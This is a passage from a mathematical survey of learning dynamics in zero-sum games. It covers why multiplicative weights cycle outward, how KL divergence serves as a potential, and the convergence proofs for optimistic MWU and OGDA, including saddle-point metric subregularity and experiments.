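The strategies cycle even though regret vanishes quickly. In continuous time, from a uniform start, the regrets of players with $n$ and $m$ actions are at most $\ln n / t$ and $\ln m / t$, and these bounds shrink faster than MWU's usual guarantee of order $1/\sqrt T$.

If no equilibrium is fully mixed, the divergence falls for a while. Mertikopoulos and colleagues take an equilibrium that uses as many actions as possible and show that every action outside it does strictly worse against it than the value of the game. The probability of playing those actions therefore goes to zero. The remaining actions form a smaller game with a fully mixed equilibrium, where the cycling continues unless each player has only one action left.

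### A discrete step moves outwards

With a finite step, the change in the divergence has an exact formula. Taking logarithms of the MWU rule gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(z^*, z_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(z^*, z_t) = \ln Z^x_t + \ln Z^y_t + \eta\,\big[f(x^*, y_t) - f(x_t, y^*)\big].$$

For a fully mixed equilibrium the bracket is again zero. The logarithm is concave, so $\ln Z^x_t \ge -\eta f(x_t, y_t)$ and $\ln Z^y_t \ge \eta f(x_t, y_t)$, and the sum cannot be negative. To leading order the increase is

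$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{x_t}(A y_t) + \mathrm{Var}_{y_t}(A^\top x_t)\Big],$$

where each variance measures how unequal a player's actions are at the moment, weighted by how often the player uses them. Away from equilibrium at least one of the variances is positive if all probabilities are.

Suppose that in matching pennies with $\eta = 0.5$, Odd shows heads with probability $x = 0.8$ and Even with probability $y = 0.6$. Heads costs Odd $2y - 1 = 0.2$ on average and tails costs $-0.2$. Odd's new weights are $0.8\,e^{-0.1} = 0.724$ for heads and $0.2\,e^{0.1} = 0.221$ for tails. They sum to $0.945$, so Odd's new probability of heads is $0.766$. Heads earns Even $2x - 1 = 0.6$ on average and tails earns $-0.6$. Even's new weights are $0.6\,e^{0.3} = 0.810$ and $0.4\,e^{-0.3} = 0.296$, which sum to $1.106$, so Even's new probability of heads is $0.732$. The divergence rises by $\ln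 0.945 + \ln 1.106 = 0.044$, compared with $0.046$ from the variance formula.

| Step | $x$ | $y$ | Duality gap | Distance from $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.316 | 0.244 |
| 1 | 0.766 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 0.353 | 0.288 |
| 2 | 0.673 | 0.823 | 0.992 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| 3 | 0.519 | 0.868 | 0.774 | 0.369 | 0.391 |

After three steps the gap is smaller than at the start, although the players are on a wider orbit. Only the divergence consistently tracks this outward movement.

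Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that this outward drift is general. Earlier analyses had bounded the growth of the divergence from above to control regret. Bailey and Piliouras instead bounded it from below, by a quantity that is never negative, and concluded that MWU moves away from a fully mixed equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some action has probability zero. The result also holds when the two players use different or even decreasing step sizes, for other regularisers, and in networks of many players.

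Cheung independently reached the same conclusion for constant steps in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, using the variance argument above. If the divergence stayed bounded, the strategies would remain in a closed region away from the boundary. They would also stay away from every fully mixed equilibrium, because the divergence from each one only rises. The variances have a positive minimum in such a region, so the divergence would grow by at least a fixed amount at each step and eventually exceed the bound. The divergence therefore grows without limit, however small the step size.

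The strategies do not settle on the boundary either, at least if the equilibrium is unique and the step size is small. Cheung shows that at least two probabilities then repeatedly fall below any positive threshold and rise back above a fixed level. For matching pennies, *Hedging in games* (2020) shows that the divergence is at least of order $\eta\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps.

### Why KL, and KL to a set

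Euclidean distance is the wrong measure for this rule even in continuous time. Suppose the replicator dynamics for matching pennies start at $x = 0.99$, $y = 0.5$, which is $0.49$ from the equilibrium. The distance rises to $0.63$ at a point where $x = y$, then falls back to $0.49$, and this happens four times per turn. The orbits are nearly circular close to the equilibrium and become more square towards the boundary.

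The general recipe uses a Bregman divergence. Given a convex function $\psi$, it is the height of $\psi$ at $p$ above the tangent taken at $q$:

$$D_\psi(p, q) = \psi(p) - \big[\psi(q) + \langle p - q,\ \nabla\psi(q) \rangle\big].$$

The Bregman divergence $D_\psi(z^*, z)$ is half the squared distance when $\psi(u) = \tfrac12\|u\|^2$, and the KL divergence when $\psi$ is the negative entropy $\sum_i u_i \ln u_i$. When it is differentiated in time, the terms containing $\dot z$ cancel, leaving $-\langle \tfrac{d}{dt}\nabla\psi(z),\, z^* - z \rangle$. Gradient play moves $z$ along $-F(z)$. MWU moves the logarithms of the probabilities along $-F(z)$, up to a shift common to all of a player's actions, which has no effect because probabilities sum to one. In both cases $\nabla\psi(z)$ moves along $-F(z)$, so the matching divergence, squared distance for gradient play and KL for MWU, changes at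 the rate $-\langle F(z), z - z^* \rangle$, which monotonicity makes non-positive.

When a game has many equilibria, the divergence to the set is the smallest one,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{Z}^*, z) = \min_{z^* \in \mathcal{Z}^*} \mathrm{KL}(z^*, z).$$

Like the distance to the set, the minimum KL divergence over equilibria never grows if the divergence from each equilibrium never does. The equilibrium that attains this minimum, the KL projection, need not be the nearest in Euclidean distance. For example, if Odd has a second, identical way of showing heads, Odd's optimal strategies are $(a, \tfrac12 - a, \tfrac12)$ for any $a$ between $0$ and $\tfrac12$. If Odd currently plays $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$, the Euclidean projection is $(0.45, 0.05, 0.5)$, which preserves the difference between the first two probabilities, while the KL projection is $(0.375, 0.125, 0.5)$, which preserves their ratio. MWU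 multiplies the probabilities of identical actions by the same factor, so the ratio stays at three to one, and the KL projection is the only equilibrium strategy Odd could converge to.

### Defects of the divergence

A small divergence is a strong guarantee. If no payoff exceeds $a$ in absolute value, then

$$\mathrm{Gap}(z) \le 2a\,\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(z^*, z)},$$

an inequality that Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, derive from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability by KL. A large divergence is harder to interpret, for three reasons.

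KL is not symmetric, so it is not a distance. The divergence from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.99, 0.01)$ is $1.61$, but the reverse is $0.64$. Convergence proofs put the equilibrium first, which is the order that gives the derivative above its simple form.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is also infinite whenever the current strategy gives probability zero to an action that the equilibrium uses. This is reasonable for MWU, because its multiplicative updates can never raise a probability from zero. But it overstates how bad the strategies are, because their gap is finite and may be small.

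Finally, the divergence can be large for strategies that look almost identical. Suppose the equilibrium plays an action one time in a hundred and the current strategy plays it with probability $10^{-50}$. With two actions, the distance between the strategies is only $0.014$, but the divergence is about $1.1$, which is larger than the divergence between $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.95, 0.05)$. Here too, the divergence reflects the long time MWU would need to bring the action back, but it is a much poorer guide to how well the player would do with the current strategy.

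The problem at the boundary is worse with other choices of $\psi$. The Euclidean version of these dynamics can reach the boundary in finite time, and payoffs then keep accumulating without changing the strategy. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) notes that the Bregman divergence does not always capture such behaviour. Like Mertikopoulos and colleagues, it therefore uses a closely related quantity, the Fenchel coupling, which compares the equilibrium with the accumulated payoffs rather than with the strategy.

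### The optimistic correction

Optimism had already tamed gradient play, and the same change works here. Optimistic MWU (OMWU) replaces the latest payoffs by a forecast, in which they change once more by as much as they did last time:

$$x_{t+1,i} \propto x_{t,i}\, e^{-\eta\,[2(A y_t)_i - (A y_{t-1})_i]}, \qquad y_{t+1,j} \propto y_{t,j}\, e^{\eta\,[2(A^\top x_t)_j - (A^\top x_{t-1})_j]}.$$

In the matching pennies example, the first step is a plain MWU step because there are no earlier payoffs, so the divergence again rises from $0.244$ to $0.288$. It then falls to $0.275$ and $0.237$ over the next two steps, whereas under MWU it rose to $0.334$ and $0.391$.

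*Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) proved that, in any matrix game with a unique equilibrium, OMWU converges to that equilibrium from a uniform start with a sufficiently small constant step. This answered a question that Syrgkanis and colleagues had raised after seeing the method stabilise in experiments. The proof has two stages, and the step size may change between them.

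In the first stage the divergence falls. By the key inequality, each step lowers it by roughly $\eta^2/2$ times the spread of the forecast payoffs, minus an error of order $\eta^3$. The divergence is therefore guaranteed to fall as long as the spread is well above $\eta$. An action with probability above $\alpha$ whose payoff differs from the average by more than $\alpha$ contributes at least $\alpha^3$ to the spread, which is of order $\eta$ when $\alpha$ is of order $\eta^{1/3}$. While such an action exists, the divergence falls by at least an amount of order $\eta^3$ per step. It starts at no more than $\ln(nm)$, so the stage lasts at most on the order of $\ln(nm)/\eta^3$ steps.

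What this delivers is a point where every action is either rare or about average, and that need not be near an equilibrium. If both players stick to one action each, all the others have probability zero and the condition holds trivially. These false solutions are the boundary problem that Orabona describes for entropy-based methods. Daskalakis and Panageas rule them out with the divergence itself. Since it has been falling from at most $\ln(nm)$, every action $i$ in the equilibrium satisfies $x^*_i \ln(1/x_i) < \ln(nm)$, so that

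$$x_i > (nm)^{-1/x^*_i}.$$

No needed action has died out, provided that $\eta^{1/3}$ is below this bound for all of them.

That proviso restricts the method to very small steps. In matching pennies it requires $\eta \le 4^{-6}$, about $0.00024$. In a two-by-two game whose equilibrium plays some action with probability $0.1$, it requires $\eta \le 4^{-30}$, about $10^{-18}$, and the bound on the length of the first stage is then of order $10^{54}$ steps. The experiments in the paper used $\eta = 0.01$, far more than the proof allows, on random games with up to 250 actions per player. The number of steps needed to come within $0.1$ of the equilibrium grew between linearly and quadratically with the number of actions. With large steps the method sometimes cycled.

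The second stage is local. Near the equilibrium OMWU behaves like a linear map acting on the current and the previous strategies, and it converges if all eigenvalues of that map are smaller than one in absolute value. An unused action $i$ of the minimiser contributes the eigenvalue $e^{-\eta[(A y^*)_i - v]}$, where $v$ is the value of the game. The actions in use contribute eigenvalues with

$$|\lambda|^2 = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 4\sigma^2}}{2},$$

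where $\sigma$ is $\eta$ times a frequency at which the players would circle each other in continuous time. In matching pennies $\sigma = \eta$, and for $\eta = 0.1$ the larger value is $0.9899$. Plain MWU has $|\lambda|^2 = 1 + \sigma^2 = 1.01$ there, the same factor as GDA on $f = xy$.

The theorem gives no rate. Wei and colleagues soon proved linear convergence with a universal constant in place of the tiny step, still assuming a unique equilibrium. Lazarsfeld and colleagues have since removed the $\eta^3$ error when the equilibrium is fully mixed. For small enough $\eta$, each OMWU step after the first lowers the divergence by between $\tfrac1{20}\eta^2 V$ and $\tfrac54\eta^2 V$, where $V$ is the sum of the two variances that drive MWU outwards. Progress is therefore slow where the variances are small, including at points near the boundary that are far from equilibrium.

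### What uniqueness bought

Daskalakis and Panageas use the uniqueness of the equilibrium at three points in the proof. It ensures that strategies with a small gap are near the equilibrium. It makes unused actions strictly worse than the value of the game, so their eigenvalues are strictly below one. It also excludes $\sigma = 0$, which would let the players shift their strategies in some direction without changing any payoff among the actions in use, and so reach another equilibrium. If there is a segment of equilibria, the map fixes every point on it, so it has an eigenvalue of exactly one along the segment and cannot contract towards a particular point.

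Daskalakis and Panageas defend the assumption of a unique equilibrium as generic, because random payoffs satisfy it with probability one. But ties like those in poker can produce a continuum of equilibria, and so can a duplicated action, as in the three-action version of matching pennies. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) gives an example from language models, where the matrix records how often people prefer one response to another and the players look for a response strategy that no other beats. Such matrices typically have infinitely many equilibria.

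The decrease in divergence does not depend on the equilibrium being unique. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) studies a relative of OMWU in which each player looks ahead by computing a response to the opponent's current strategy. The analysis fixes any equilibrium, tracks the KL divergence from that equilibrium, and shows that play reaches an approximate equilibrium whose accuracy depends on the step size. Proving convergence to an exact equilibrium without uniqueness was harder, and for OMWU the proofs came years after 2018.

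## Linear convergence to the whole equilibrium set, 2020 and 2021

Neither Popov's proof for OGDA nor Daskalakis and Panageas's proof for OMWU gave a convergence rate for matrix games. Rates for OGDA existed only for unconstrained players or strongly curved payoffs. Wei and colleagues proved that on any matrix game, the distance from OGDA's iterates to the equilibrium set shrinks exponentially. Their result holds from any starting point, with an ordinary step size, and for any number of equilibria.

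Tseng had already proved a linear rate for the extragradient method, but the method is less suitable for players who learn by repeated play, because its regret against a hostile opponent can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. OGDA keeps its regret low against any opponent.

### One step of OGDA

The players maintain two sequences. The base points $z_t$ record their progress, and the trial points $z'_t$ are the strategies they actually play. Starting from $z_1 = z'_0$, the updates are Popov's:

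$$z'_t = \Pi_{\mathcal{Z}}(z_t - \eta F(z'_{t-1})), \qquad z_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{Z}}(z_t - \eta F(z'_t)).$$

In the trial step, last round's gradient serves as a guess at this round's.

In slides on the paper, Wei and colleagues show what the guess does when there are no constraints. Let the trial point be $z'_t = z_t - \eta M_t$ for any guess $M_t$. For every equilibrium $z^*$,

$$\|z_{t+1} - z^*\|^2 \le \|z_t - z^*\|^2 + \eta^2\big(\|F(z'_t) - M_t\|^2 - \|M_t\|^2\big).$$

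The distance falls whenever the error of the guess is smaller than the guess. GDA sets $M_t = 0$, so its error is the whole gradient and the bound allows the distance to grow. The proximal point method's guess has no error. Extragradient uses $F(z_t)$ as its guess and OGDA uses $F(z'_{t-1})$, and both guesses are accurate if the step is small.

With constraints, the derivation begins like Popov's, but it allows any point $w$ of $\mathcal{Z}$ in place of an equilibrium. The obtuse angles at the two projections give

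$$2\eta\langle F(z'_t), z'_t - w \rangle \le \|z_t - w\|^2 - \|z_{t+1} - w\|^2 - \|z_{t+1} - z'_t\|^2 - \|z'_t - z_t\|^2 + E_t,$$

where $E_t = 2\eta\langle F(z'_t) - F(z'_{t-1}),\, z'_t - z_{t+1} \rangle$ is the price of the guess. The points $z'_t$ and $z_{t+1}$ are projections of two points that differ by $\eta(F(z'_t) - F(z'_{t-1}))$, so they are at most that far apart. Hence $E_t \le 2\eta^2L^2\|z'_t - z'_{t-1}\|^2$. If $\eta \le 1/(8L)$, this is at most $\tfrac1{32}\|z'_t - z'_{t-1}\|^2$, which in turn is at most $\tfrac1{16}\|z'_t - z_t\|^2 + \tfrac1{16}\|z_t - z'_{t-1}\|^2$. The one-step inequality is therefore

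$$2\eta\langle F(z'_t), z'_t - w \rangle \le \|z_t - w\|^2 - \|z_{t+1} - w\|^2 - \|z_{t+1} - z'_t\|^2 - \tfrac{15}{16}\|z'_t - z_t\|^2 + \tfrac1{16}\|z_t - z'_{t-1}\|^2.$$

### A potential for the whole set

The point $w$ is free, and it may change from step to step. Let it be $p_t$, the projection of the current base point $z_t$ onto $\mathcal{Z}^*$. Since $p_t$ is an equilibrium, the left-hand side is non-negative and can go. On the right, $\|z_t - p_t\|$ is exactly the distance from $z_t$ to the set. The next point may have a different projection, but no equilibrium is nearer to $z_{t+1}$ than its own projection, so $\mathrm{dist}(z_{t+1}, \mathcal{Z}^*) \le \|z_{t+1} - p_t\|$. Making this replacement gives

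$$\mathrm{dist}(z_{t+1}, \mathcal{Z}^*)^2 \le \mathrm{dist}(z_t, \mathcal{Z}^*)^2 - \|z_{t+1} - z'_t\|^2 - \tfrac{15}{16}\|z'_t - z_t\|^2 + \tfrac1{16}\|z_t - z'_{t-1}\|^2.$$

Only the last term has the wrong sign, and as in Popov's proof the cure is to include it in the measure of progress:

$$\Theta_t = \mathrm{dist}(z_t, \mathcal{Z}^*)^2 + \tfrac1{16}\|z_t - z'_{t-1}\|^2.$$

Write $\zeta_t = \|z_{t+1} - z'_t\|^2 + \|z'_t - z_t\|^2$ for the squared movement during round $t$. Then

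$$\Theta_{t+1} \le \Theta_t - \tfrac{15}{16}\,\zeta_t.$$

The potential never rises, and it falls by almost the full squared movement. Because $z_1 = z'_0$, it starts at exactly the squared distance.

### Saddle-point metric subregularity

A rate requires a lower bound on the movement, since the players could in principle be far from every equilibrium and barely move. For a projected step, the obtuse-angle property gives, for every $w$ in $\mathcal{Z}$,

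$$\eta\langle F(z'_t), z_{t+1} - w \rangle \le \|z_{t+1} - z_t\|\,\|z_{t+1} - w\|.$$

Replacing $F(z'_t)$ by $F(z_{t+1})$ costs at most $\tfrac18\|z'_t - z_{t+1}\|\,\|z_{t+1} - w\|$. Dividing by $\|z_{t+1} - w\|$, using the triangle inequality and squaring leads to

$$\zeta_t \ge \frac{32}{81}\,\eta^2\left(\sup_{w \in \mathcal{Z}} \frac{\langle F(z_{t+1}), z_{t+1} - w \rangle}{\|z_{t+1} - w\|}\right)^2 .$$

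The vector $-F(z)$ is the sum of a part that points out of $\mathcal{Z}$, which the projection removes, and a part along directions in which the players can move. Away from equilibrium, the supremum is the length of the second part. If this length is large, a short step is impossible.

Wei and colleagues therefore require this available push to be large whenever the distance is large. Their condition, saddle-point metric subregularity (SP-MS), asks for constants $C > 0$ and $\beta \ge 0$ such that for every $z$ in $\mathcal{Z}$ outside $\mathcal{Z}^*$

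$$\sup_{w \in \mathcal{Z}} \frac{\langle F(z), z - w \rangle}{\|z - w\|} \ge C\ \mathrm{dist}(z, \mathcal{Z}^*)^{\beta + 1}.$$

For $\beta = 0$, the push is at least a constant multiple of the distance. This is equivalent to the metric subregularity of the previous section, with $C = 1/c$, holding on all of $\mathcal{Z}$ rather than only near an equilibrium. For $\beta > 0$, the push may fade faster than the distance, so the players may slow down as they approach the set.

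### Linear and polynomial rates

Suppose first that $\beta = 0$. Split the guaranteed drop as $\tfrac{15}{16}\zeta_t = \tfrac12\zeta_t + \tfrac7{16}\zeta_t$. Use the condition on the first half, and on the rest keep only $\|z_{t+1} - z'_t\|^2$:

$$\tfrac{15}{16}\,\zeta_t \ge \tfrac{16}{81}\eta^2C^2\ \mathrm{dist}(z_{t+1}, \mathcal{Z}^*)^2 + \tfrac7{16}\|z_{t+1} - z'_t\|^2 \ge \lambda\,\Theta_{t+1}, \qquad \lambda = \min\big\{\tfrac{16}{81}\eta^2C^2,\ \tfrac12\big\}.$$

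Hence $\Theta_{t+1} \le \Theta_t/(1 + \lambda)$, which is linear convergence. The played strategy $z'_t$ is close to $z_{t+1}$, and its squared distance to the set is at most $32\,\Theta_{t+1}$, so

$$\mathrm{dist}(z'_t, \mathcal{Z}^*)^2 \le 32\,(1 + \lambda)^{-t}\ \mathrm{dist}(z_1, \mathcal{Z}^*)^2.$$

Wei and colleagues state the bound with $64$ in place of $32$. They use $\eta \le 1/(8L)$ throughout, but remark that any $\eta < 1/(2L)$ gives a linear rate.

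Although this argument does not refer to a particular equilibrium, the one-step inequality holds for every equilibrium. By the earlier argument for Fejér monotone sequences, the base points therefore converge to a single equilibrium at the same linear rate.

For $\beta > 0$ the condition bounds the drop by a multiple of $\mathrm{dist}(z_{t+1}, \mathcal{Z}^*)^{2(\beta+1)}$. The movement term is bounded, so its square is at least a constant times its own power $2(\beta + 1)$. Together the two terms give, for some $C' > 0$,

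$$\Theta_{t+1} \le \Theta_t - C'\,\Theta_{t+1}^{\beta+1}.$$

In the continuous version, $\dot\Theta = -C'\,\Theta^{\beta+1}$, the quantity $\Theta^{-\beta}$ grows at the constant rate $\beta C'$, so $\Theta$ shrinks like $t^{-1/\beta}$. The discrete recursion gives a bound of the same order, so the squared distance is at most of order $1/t$ for $\beta = 1$ and $1/\sqrt t$ for $\beta = 2$. Halving the bound on the distance takes $4^\beta$ times as many steps.

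### Which problems satisfy the condition

Bilinear games on polytopes, which are bounded sets with finitely many flat faces, such as the set of mixed strategies, satisfy this condition with $\beta = 0$. For matrix games the constant follows from the error bound $\mathrm{dist}(z, \mathcal{Z}^*) \le \kappa(A)\,\mathrm{Gap}(z)$. The gap is the largest value of $\langle F(z), z - w \rangle$ over $w$, and no two pairs of mixed strategies are more than $2$ apart. The supremum is therefore at least $\mathrm{Gap}(z)/2$, so $C$ can be $1/(2\kappa(A))$.

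Wei and colleagues found their own proof for all polytopes before they noticed that the lemma of Gilpin, Peña and Sandholm gives a shorter one. Their proof resembles that of Hoffman's theorem. The minimiser's optimal strategies satisfy two conditions: they obey the inequalities that define $\mathcal{X}$, and no response by the maximiser earns more than the value of the game. Every strategy in $\mathcal{X}$ meets the first condition, so if one is far from optimal, some response must earn well above the value. The gap measures exactly this excess. The proof works for any number of equilibria.

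Strong convexity in $x$ and strong concavity in $y$ also give $\beta = 0$. If both have modulus $\gamma$, choosing $w = z^*$ in the supremum shows that $C = \gamma/2$ works.

An example with $\beta > 0$ has two actions per player and the payoff

$$f(x, y) = x_1^{2n} - x_1y_1 - y_1^{2n}$$

for an integer $n > 2$. At the only equilibrium both players always use their second action, so $x_1 = y_1 = 0$. In $\langle F(z), z - z^* \rangle$ the two products $x_1y_1$ cancel and leave $2n(x_1^{2n} + y_1^{2n})$, from which the condition follows with $\beta = 2n - 2$.

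This exponent is the smallest possible because of the points where $y_1 = 0$. There the maximiser cannot lower $y_1$ further, and the minimiser's gradient comes only from $x_1^{2n}$. OGDA reaches such points because the maximiser keeps lowering $y_1$ while $x_1$ is positive, and the projection soon holds $y_1$ at zero. After that $x_1$ falls by about $\eta n x_1^{2n-1}$ per step, so it shrinks like $t^{-1/(2n-2)}$. For $n = 3$ the largest step size in the theorem is about $0.004$. Bringing $x_1$ down to $0.1$ then takes about 200,000 steps, and reaching $0.05$ takes 16 times as many.

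### A curved boundary

Bilinear payoffs do not guarantee a linear rate when the strategy sets are curved. Wei and colleagues give both players the set of points $(a, b)$ with $0 \le a \le \tfrac12$, $0 \le b \le \tfrac14$ and $b \ge a^2$, whose lower edge is a parabola, and the payoff

$$f(x, y) = x_2y_1 - x_1y_2.$$

The only equilibrium has both players at the origin. From the corner $(\tfrac12, \tfrac14)$ with a step size of at most $1/64$, the players make identical moves and stay on the parabola. When both are at $(u, u^2)$, the push on each is $(u^2, -u)$, which points almost straight down, into the boundary. The parabola's direction there is $(1, 2u)$, so the push along it is $u^2 - 2u^2 = -u^2$, up to a factor close to one. The players slide towards the origin at a speed proportional to $u^2$, so $u$ shrinks like $1/(\eta t)$. With $\eta = 1/64$ they need about 1,300 steps to reach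 $u = 0.05$ and about ten times as many to reach $0.005$.

Wei and colleagues prove the lower bound by showing that one step lowers the first coordinate of the base point by at most $4\eta$ times its square. By induction, this coordinate is at least $1/(2t)$, so the squared distance falls no faster than order $1/t^2$. The duality gap is misleadingly small along the whole path because it equals $u^3/2$. At $u = 0.1$, the players are $0.14$ from the equilibrium, but the gap is $0.0005$.

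The paper verifies SP-MS for this game with $\beta = 3$, but does not show that a smaller exponent would fail. Along the path, the quantity that SP-MS bounds from below is of order $u^2$, so $\beta$ cannot be less than $1$. The guaranteed rate for $\beta = 3$ is $t^{-1/3}$, far slower than the actual convergence from this starting point.

| Problem | $\beta$ | Guaranteed decay of squared distance | Decay along the path described |
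|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear on polytopes | $0$ | exponential | exponential |
| Strongly convex-concave | $0$ | exponential | exponential |
| $x_1^{2n} - x_1y_1 - y_1^{2n}$, two actions each | $2n - 2$ | $t^{-1/(2n-2)}$ | $t^{-1/(n-1)}$ |
| Bilinear on a parabola-shaped set | $3$ | $t^{-1/3}$ | $t^{-2}$ |

Flatter curves make convergence slower. In experiments with $b \ge a^n$ for $n = 2, 4, 6$ and $8$, the distance fell like a power of $t$ in every case. The sliding argument predicts an exponent of $-1/(n-1)$, so for $n = 8$ halving the distance would take 128 times as many steps.

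A polygon with many short edges can approximate the parabola as closely as one likes, and OGDA converges linearly on every such polygon. The linear rate must therefore become arbitrarily slow as the edges get shorter, because otherwise OGDA would also converge linearly on the parabola.

### The size of the constant

For a matrix game, $L = \|A\|$. With $\eta = 1/(8\|A\|)$ and $C = 1/(2\kappa(A))$, the rate is

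$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1296\ \kappa(A)^2\,\|A\|^2}.$$

The analogous bound for extragradient in the previous section had $36$ in place of $1296$.

Such a bound can be far from the actual behaviour, as in the game $A_\delta$ of Cai and colleagues. For $\delta = 0.01$, $\kappa$ is about $141$ and $\|A\|$ about $1.15$. The starting point is again $x = (1, 0)$ and $y = (0, 1)$, at distance $0.70$ from the equilibrium. The theorem guarantees a fiftyfold reduction in the base points' distance after about 270 million steps. OGDA achieves it in about 900 steps, following the same path as extragradient, on which only the maximiser moves.

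Much of the discrepancy arises because the potential argument in the proof uses only the squared length of each step. On that path every step has length $0.00077$, and its square is about $0.0000006$. But every step leads straight towards the maximiser's equilibrium strategy, so the first step lowers the squared distance by twice the distance times the step length, about $0.0011$. The squared length measures progress accurately when the players circle an equilibrium, as for $f = xy$, because they never head towards it. When they do head towards it, the bound is pessimistic, which also explains why the last two rows of the table show faster decay than the theorem guarantees.

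For matrix games, the theorem is therefore useful mainly because it proves exponential decay from the first step for every payoff matrix. It gives a poor estimate of the number of steps. The step size depends only on $L$, so a player can run the method without knowing $\kappa(A)$.

One guarantee in the paper does not involve $C$ at all. Summing the drops in the potential shows that the total squared movement is at most $\tfrac{16}{15}\,\mathrm{dist}(z_1, \mathcal{Z}^*)^2$. The movement also bounds the available push at the played strategies, and on a bounded set of diameter $D$ the gap is at most $D$ times the available push. The squares of the gaps therefore have a bounded sum, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality

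$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{Gap}(z'_t) = O\!\left(\frac{D^2}{\eta\sqrt T}\right).$$

For matrix games, the average gap over the $T$ rounds is at most about $74\,\|A\|/\sqrt T$. At least one round therefore has a gap that small, but that round need not be the last.

### Multiplicative weights with a unique equilibrium

For OMWU, Wei and colleagues assume payoffs between $-1$ and $1$, a uniform start, a step size of at most $1/8$ and a unique equilibrium $z^*$. The one-step inequality carries over with KL divergence in place of half the squared distance, and the potential becomes

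$$\Theta_t = \mathrm{KL}(z^*, z_t) + \tfrac1{16}\,\mathrm{KL}(z_t, z'_{t-1}).$$

It falls in each round by at least $\tfrac{15}{16}$ of the movement $\zeta_t$, which is now $\mathrm{KL}(z_{t+1}, z'_t) + \mathrm{KL}(z'_t, z_t)$. The lower bound on the movement is different, and it comes in two stages.

Far from equilibrium, the proof gives only $\zeta_t \ge \eta^2C_1\,\mathrm{KL}(z^*, z_{t+1})^2$ for a constant $C_1$ that depends on the game. The square appears because the divergence is linear in the probability on unused actions, while the general lower bound on the movement is quadratic in it. The resulting recursion is the one for $\beta = 1$, so the divergence falls like $1/t$.

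Once the strategies are close to $z^*$, every action unused in $z^*$ earns clearly less than the actions in use. Its probability shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step, and the movement contains a term proportional to that probability. This yields $\zeta_t \ge \eta^2C_2\,\mathrm{KL}(z^*, z_{t+1})$, which gives a linear rate. Overall, $\mathrm{KL}(z^*, z'_t) \le C_3(1 + C_4)^{-t}$, with constants that depend on the payoff matrix.

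The proof for OMWU relies on the equilibrium $z^*$ being unique because of the responses it uses to detect a deviation from $z^*$. An OMWU step changes the logarithms of the probabilities, and the proof can control these only for actions that $z^*$ plays with positive probability, since the probabilities of the others may be arbitrarily small. It therefore considers only responses made of actions that $z^*$ plays. At a second equilibrium, no such response would gain anything, although the strategies would be at a positive distance from $z^*$. The proof for OGDA avoids this problem by changing its comparison point at every step.

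The logarithms make the constant $C_1$ very small. The proof uses the same floor as the 2018 proof, $(nm)^{-1/z^*_i}$ for an action with equilibrium probability $z^*_i$, and $C_1$ contains the fourth power of the smallest such floor. In the earlier example of a two-by-two game where some action has equilibrium probability $0.1$, the step size can now be $1/8$, compared with about $10^{-18}$ in the 2018 proof, but the bound on the length of the first stage is still more than $10^{34}$ steps.

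Anagnostides and Sandholm observe that this analysis gives an exponential bound at best, whatever the geometry of the game. This is because an equilibrium that mixes $k$ actions plays at least one of them with probability $1/k$ or less, so the floor is at most $(nm)^{-k}$. For ten actions in a $32 \times 32$ game, that is about $10^{-30}$.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues asked how much of this is real. For games with a unique, fully mixed equilibrium and a small enough constant step size, they prove

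$$\mathrm{KL}(z^*, z_{t+1}) \le \Big(1 - \tfrac1{20}\,\eta^2\sigma^2 w_t^2\Big)\,\mathrm{KL}(z^*, z_t),$$

where $w_t$ is the smallest probability in the current strategies and $\sigma$ measures how strongly payoffs react to changes in strategy. The two factors are independent: one family of games has a uniform equilibrium and arbitrarily small $\sigma$, and another has $\sigma = \tfrac12$ and an equilibrium arbitrarily near a pure strategy.

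With the floor on $w_t$ inserted, this bound improves on that of Wei and colleagues by a factor exponential in $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the smallest equilibrium probability. For $\delta = 0.1$ in a two-by-two game, it still guarantees only that the divergence falls by a factor of $e$ within $10^{18}$ steps. Some exponential dependence on $1/\delta$ is unavoidable. For any number of steps $T$, Lazarsfeld and colleagues construct a two-by-two game and a set of starting points for which the divergence at every step $t \le T$ is at least $\exp(-40\,\eta^2e^{-1/\delta}\,t)$ times its initial value.

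### Experiments

Wei and colleagues tested both methods on a $32 \times 32$ game with payoffs drawn uniformly from $[-1, 1]$ and then rescaled so that $\|A\| = 1$. They approximated the equilibrium by running OGDA for much longer, and checked that OMWU converged to the same point. For every step size at which the methods converged, the KL divergence eventually followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as the theorems predict. The distance and the duality gap behaved similarly.

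Larger steps gave faster convergence up to a limit. OMWU diverged only once $\eta$ reached 11, nearly ninety times the largest step its theorem allows. This is partly because multiplicative updates change each probability in proportion to its size, so with many actions a given step size moves the strategies much less than it would in OGDA.

OGDA converged faster than OMWU. This was unexpected, because researchers usually prefer OMWU on mixed strategies, where its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. A single random game is weak evidence for a general ranking, but OGDA also converged linearly and faster than OMWU in a second experiment, on the strongly convex-concave payoff $x_1^2 - y_1^2 + 2x_1y_1$. An earlier comparison by other researchers had found the opposite, and Wei and colleagues suspect that it used a different version of OGDA.

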